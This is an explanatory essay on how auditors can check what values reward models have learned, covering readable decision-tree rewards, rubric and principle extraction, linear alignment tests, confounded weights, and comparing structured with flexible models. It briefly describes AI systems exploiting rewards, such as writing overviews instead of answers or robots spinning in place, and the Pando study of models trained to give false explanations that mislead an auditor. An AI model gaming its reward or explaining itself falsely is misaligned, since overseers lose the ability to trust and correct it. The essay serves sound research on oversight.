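Developers can add a criterion once they notice an exploit. In early experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues found that their model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer, so they added to every checklist a requirement to reply directly and leave out irrelevant material. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) automated this by comparing pairs of answers during training and turning the differences into new criteria. This improved results by up to 8 percentage points over human-written rubrics alone. But this method can add criteria only for faults that the comparison reveals, and a wrong dose in a confident, well-organised answer may be hard to spot.

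## What structured models allow an auditor to check

A developer can add a missing criterion only after somebody notices the failure it would have prevented. An outside auditor tries to find such failures in advance by working out what values a system has inferred from people. The auditor can read the model, test it on chosen cases, or compare it with a second model.

### Reading a reward model

*Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2024) points out that if people can't read a learned reward, they may have to train a whole system on it to check whether it matches what they wanted. A weighted sum of a few named features is easy to read, but it can't express a threshold, such as a minimum safe altitude, unless the designer already knows where to set it.

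A decision tree can learn thresholds from data and still be readable. It asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, and each path through the questions ends in a leaf with a fixed reward. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, fitted such trees to comparisons between simulated jet flights, using 30 features chosen with the help of aerospace engineers. Their method has four steps:

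1. It gives each flight a score, using the Bradley–Terry rule.
2. It sets each leaf's reward to the average score per second of the flights that pass through it, weighted by the time they spend there.
3. It repeatedly adds the question that most reduces the number of wrongly predicted comparisons.
4. It removes questions that contribute too little.

For example, suppose two 20-second flights score 10 and −30, or 0.5 and −1.5 per second. A leaf containing four seconds of the better flight and one second of the worse one gets a reward of (4 × 0.5 − 1 × 1.5) / 5 = 0.1.

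Bewley and colleagues wrote a formula for good flying in each of three tasks and used it, instead of pilots, to judge 1,000 comparisons of 200 flights. They then trained the simulated jet on the learned reward. In the table, 0% means that the jet flew as well as one trained on the true formula, and 100% means that it flew no better than one with random controls. The figures are medians of ten runs.

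| Task | Neural network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Turn and follow another jet | 0% | 12% |
| Chase a jet that moves erratically | −3% | 4% |
| Approach a runway | 1% | 5% |

The trees had about 20 leaves, few enough to read, and performed nearly as well as the network on two of the tasks. The gap was largest for following, where the true formula was a weighted sum, which a tree can only approximate in steps. The network received the same 30 handcrafted features as the trees, including everything in the true formulas, so the experiment compares two ways of combining those features and does not test learning from raw inputs.

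Bewley and colleagues then read the best tree for the chase, which had 17 leaves. The true formula was:

reward = −(|distance − 20| + 10 × line-of-sight error + 5 × roll + 100 if altitude is below 50)

The tree got the altitude limit exactly right. Its penalty for flying too low was traceable to 49 comparisons, all of them against the flight that broke the limit. But the tree missed the ideal distance of 20. Its lowest threshold for distance was 43.3, so it gave no direct reward for staying at 20 rather than closing to 5. It also used features that were not in the formula, and one of its leaves was based on a single second of one flight.

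Watching the jet fly would probably not have revealed these faults, because the jet scored slightly better than one trained on the true formula. But Bewley and colleagues recognised the missing distance only because they had written the formula. An auditor reading a tree learned from real pilots would see 43.3 and have to ask the pilots whether it was right.

### Recovering readable criteria from black boxes

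Most developers use reward models that nobody can read. An auditor can instead look for readable criteria in the comparisons used for training.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose principles that would explain each choice raters made between two answers, such as preferring the more polite one. A program merges near-duplicates, counts how often each principle agrees with the raters, and keeps the best few as a "constitution". A language model then uses the constitution to judge new pairs of answers, and the researchers measure how often its choices match the raters'.

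This test shows little when raters' choices already match a language model's defaults, since the model would make the same choices without any principles. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed every choice in one dataset. Without a constitution, the language model matched 27% of the reversed choices. With a constitution extracted from 65 comparisons, GPT-4o matched 66%. A later test using 324 comparisons did no better, at 61%.

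They also looked for principles that suggest bias and checked them on about 13,000 comparisons. In one dataset, a preference for numbered lists matched 73% of the choices where it applied. In two other datasets, a preference for overly long answers matched about 57%.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, look for features instead of principles. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the difference between two answers using 32 features for each dataset, about four of which apply to a typical pair. A language model names the features, and a logistic regression estimates how each one affects the choice between answers, controlling for length.

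Movva and colleagues measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The readable features scored 0.672 on average, and an ordinary reward model scored 0.766. By their calculation, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. They also compared the features with reasons raters had written. In 60.4% of cases, the rater's reason matched at least one feature that applied to the pair, compared with 33.3% for features that didn't apply. This is moderate support, because people often can't say accurately why they chose something.

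The features can be useful even if incomplete. In data from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Some of the refused requests were harmful, so a model trained on these data would learn to comply with harmful requests. Relabelling the harmful examples raised safety results on RewardBench 2 by 37% without reducing overall performance.

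Both methods describe the comparisons, but a network trained on them may still rely on something else. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests the reward model itself. It trains a language model to name behaviours that explain why one answer scored higher than another. It then adds the named behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. If the explanation is right, the lower score should rise and the higher one should fall.

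The explanations predicted 82% to 92% of the reward models' choices, but only 38% to 48% of the named behaviours passed the test in both directions. For behaviours named by GPT-4o, 35% to 38% passed. The rewriting may have caused some of the failures, since it can change more than one thing. Even so, a reason that predicts a model's choices may not be what causes them.

### Why linear rewards allow short tests

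An auditor can test a model without being able to read it, but has to know how many test cases are enough. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, very few may be needed.

Take the user from the first example, whose weights were −0.5 for each hundred words and 0.8 for each worked example. An auditor wants to know whether an assistant has learned these preferences, and asks it two questions:

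- Is one more worked example worth 150 extra words? The right answer is yes, because 0.8 − 0.75 = 0.05.
- Is it worth 170 extra words? The right answer is no, because 0.8 − 0.85 = −0.05.

Let E be the assistant's weight on a worked example and L its penalty for a hundred words. If it answers both questions correctly, then:

1.5 × L < E < 1.7 × L

L must be positive, because otherwise the left side could not be smaller than the right, and so E must be positive too. Two answers have fixed the direction of both preferences and narrowed the trade-off between them to a small range. This result holds for every pair of answers the assistant will ever rank, as long as its reward is a weighted sum of these two features.

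Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, extended this idea to robots that plan over many steps. They call a robot aligned if every plan that is best by its own reward is also best by the human's. Each comparison between two paths gives one inequality:

robot's weights × (features of the better path − features of the worse path) > 0

Their program finds a set of inequalities that only an aligned robot can satisfy, then drops any that follow from the others. In a small grid with a goal, dry ground and water, two comparisons were enough to test whether the robot preferred reaching the goal to crossing more ground, and crossing ground to entering water. Together these imply that it prefers the goal to the water, so that comparison was unnecessary. If the robot can report its reward for a given state, the test needs at most one question per feature, because solving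 for k unknown feature weights takes at most k equations.

In a driving simulation, Brown and colleagues built tests from a simulated person's answers. One six-question test classified every reward correctly. In a pilot study, a test built from real people's answers was 72% accurate. The difference may come partly from people answering inconsistently and partly from features that don't capture everything they care about.

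The guarantees depend on the strong assumptions that the robot acts rationally, shares the human's features, and answers questions using the reward it acts on. A neural network could get both questions about worked examples right and still favour long answers to medical questions, because nothing forces it to make the same trade-off everywhere. Watching a robot act can't prove exact alignment either, since a robot that acts partly at random may act differently next time.

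Brown and colleagues also proved, without requiring a weighted sum, that two specially designed environments are enough to check approximate alignment across an infinite family of environments with the same states. But the tester must be free to design both environments and must see what the robot would do in every state of each, which could be a huge number of states.

### How a readable model can mislead

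Suppose raters value answers by their accuracy and length:

true utility = 0.5 × accuracy + 1.0 × length

Suppose also that more accurate answers tend to be longer, so that length rises by 0.8 for each unit of accuracy. If the designer leaves length out, a linear fit credits accuracy with the effect of the length that usually comes with it:

weight on accuracy = 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.8 = 1.3

(A Bradley–Terry fit gives a somewhat lower figure, because the remaining variation in length makes the choices look noisier.)

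An auditor who reads this model will be right to conclude that the system gives accuracy a weight of 1.3, but wrong to think the raters do. If politeness has a weight of 0.8 and is unrelated to the other features, the system will give up a unit of politeness for a unit of accuracy, although the raters would rather keep the politeness.

Adding length to the model helps only if length and accuracy vary separately in the data. If length were always 0.8 times accuracy, every pair of weights that satisfies accuracy weight + 0.8 × length weight = 1.3 would fit equally well. The table shows three such pairs and the change in utility each predicts.

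| Weights on accuracy and length | Accuracy +1, length +0.8 | Accuracy +1, same length | Same accuracy, length +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1.3 and 0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 2.1 and −1.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 | −1.0 |

All three models make the same predictions on answers like those in the data, but they differ on whether raters like length, dislike it or don't care. Features are rarely this closely correlated, but a strong correlation is enough to make the weights unreliable. A correlation of 0.95 makes the variance of each fitted weight about ten times what it would be with uncorrelated features. Findeis and colleagues warn that several constitutions may likewise explain the same choices equally well.

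The remedy is to collect comparisons that separate the features, such as pairs of equally accurate answers with different lengths. Movva and colleagues' method can show whether a dataset contains such differences before anyone pays raters to judge it.

A network that reads the whole answer can detect length without being told to, but its reward may still be poor. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that five high-quality reward models still had problems with length, flattery and overconfidence. If raters prefer long answers, a structured model may absorb that preference into another weight, while a flexible model may learn it and pass it on to the system it trains.

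Asking people whether a readable summary describes them is not a reliable check. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model name ten dimensions on which options differ, such as emotional depth for films. They then fitted weights on these dimensions to 20 choices per person. Compared with ten random dimensions, the named dimensions improved predictions by 8.1 percentage points for moral dilemmas and 6.8 for films.

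Some participants also saw what the program had inferred from each choice and could remove inferences they thought were wrong. For moral dilemmas, this raised accuracy by a further 4.5 points. For films, it had no significant effect on accuracy, but participants clearly preferred the summaries that included their corrections. People may like a description because they helped to write it, or because it fits how they see themselves.

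### When the explanation and the system differ

An account of how a system works may look accurate to an auditor and still be wrong. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten facts, such as whether logging was on. Each model followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the facts. Some models learned to explain the rule correctly, some learned to give a false explanation based on other facts, and some were not trained to give explanations.

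A larger language model served as the auditor. It received ten decisions from the model being audited, inferred a rule from them, and used that rule to predict other decisions. In some tests it also received the model's explanations, or the results of relevance patching, a method that uses the network's internals to estimate how much each fact contributed to a decision.

| What the auditor saw | No training in explaining | True explanations | False explanations |
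|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 75% | 73% | 75% |
| Decisions and explanations | 76% | 82% | 73% |
| Decisions and relevance patching | 80% | 79% | 79% |

True explanations helped the auditor more than looking inside the network did, but false ones made the auditor slightly less accurate than having no explanation. Relevance patching helped by a similar amount in all three cases. Several other ways of looking inside the network were little or no better than the ten decisions alone. When the rule used four facts and the model had no training in explaining itself, the auditor was right only about 60% of the time with any method, compared with about 50% for guessing. Real reward models use far more than four facts, so this result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to understand them from a few examples.

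Researchers can first test a method on systems whose values they already know. *IR³* (2026) describes a way to reconstruct the reward that shaped a language model, and tests it on models trained with five known rewards. But there is no single accepted measure of whether an explanation is faithful. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) puts eight existing measures into a common form.

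### The dispute over readable models

Problems like these are the basis of a well-known argument by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. In a 2019 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Rudin called on developers to use readable models for high-stakes decisions and to give up explaining black boxes. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When a decision could seriously harm someone, people need to know how the system reached it.
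2. A separate explanation of a black box can't be right in every case. If it were, it could replace the black box.
3. When the inputs are meaningful features, developers can often find a readable model that is about as accurate.
4. So they should use a readable model for such decisions, instead of explaining an unreadable one.

The results from He and colleagues and from Zhong and colleagues support the second premise. Critics usually dispute the third, arguing that readable models lose accuracy when tasks are complex and data is plentiful. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that a black-box reward model may be preferable to their own method when accuracy is critical.

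Which side is right seems to depend on the inputs. In the kidney studies, each patient had four or five recorded features, and a weighted sum predicted people's choices at least as well as a neural network. On the Moral Machine data, the choice model matched the network only after growing to about 210 weights, when it was no longer easy to read. On free text, Movva and colleagues' readable features achieved two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. Rudin's argument is therefore strong for decisions like allocating kidneys, where the relevant facts are few and already recorded, and much weaker for judging a chatbot's answers.

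Lower accuracy may also be a smaller drawback of readable models than it appears. Tien and colleagues' reward networks predicted over 90% of held-out comparisons correctly, yet robots trained with them spun in place or failed to scratch an itch. A readable reward that predicted slightly fewer comparisons correctly but left out irrelevant inputs might have been safer.

However, a system with a readable structure can still have parts that are hard to inspect. Anyone can see how a rubric weights its criteria, but a language model judges whether an answer meets them. If the model gives credit for a warning that the answer never states, the weights won't reveal the error.

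### Investigating disagreements between two models

A developer can also deploy the flexible model and have an auditor investigate the cases where it disagrees most with a structured one. This reverses scientific regret minimization, since the structured model helps to find possible faults in the flexible one.

Comparing two models avoids a problem with listing the network's largest errors. Agrawal and colleagues found with the Moral Machine that many of the largest gaps between a model and the data are noise, and that this gets worse as the number of different cases grows. If the noise is normally distributed, the largest upward error is typically about 2.5 standard deviations among 100 cases and about 4.9 among a million. The gap between two models' predictions for a case doesn't include the noise in that case's test data.

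Disagreements between the two models can also reveal a missing feature. In the example with accuracy and length, suppose two answers are equally accurate but one is longer by one unit. A well-trained network predicts that raters will choose the longer answer 73% of the time, while the structured model without length predicts 50%. An auditor who read a few dozen such disagreements would soon notice that length affects the raters' choices. Someone would then have to decide whether to respect the preference for longer answers as a value or correct it as a bias.

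When two models disagree, either could be wrong, so the auditor has to ask people about the disputed cases. When the Moral Machine models disagreed about the pregnant woman and the cat, the network was nearly right. With the feeding robot, the network was wrong, and a handwritten rule that rewarded closeness to the mouth would have been right. A small survey can be enough. If 50 people judge each of 20 cases (1,000 answers in total), each observed share has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish the choice model's prediction of 41% for the pregnant woman from the network's 80%.

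Developers can use audit findings to repair the model. He and colleagues used their explanations to identify behaviours that a reward model favoured for no good reason, then added those behaviours to answers that people had rejected. They trained the reward model to keep ranking these answers lower, which made it harder to exploit and largely preserved its general performance.

Comparing the two models won't reveal a mistake that both make. If the structured model includes length as a feature and both models learned from raters who like long answers, they will agree that longer is better. An auditor should also compare the models on behaviour that the trained system produces, as well as on cases like those in the training data, because Tien and colleagues' held-out comparisons gave little warning of the spinning arm.

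The network also needs enough data. If it has learned from only a few hundred comparisons, many of its disagreements with the structured model will come from chance patterns in its training data, and the auditor will spend most of the time investigating those. Below the crossover point, the structured model is more accurate as well as readable, so a developer can deploy it without losing accuracy.
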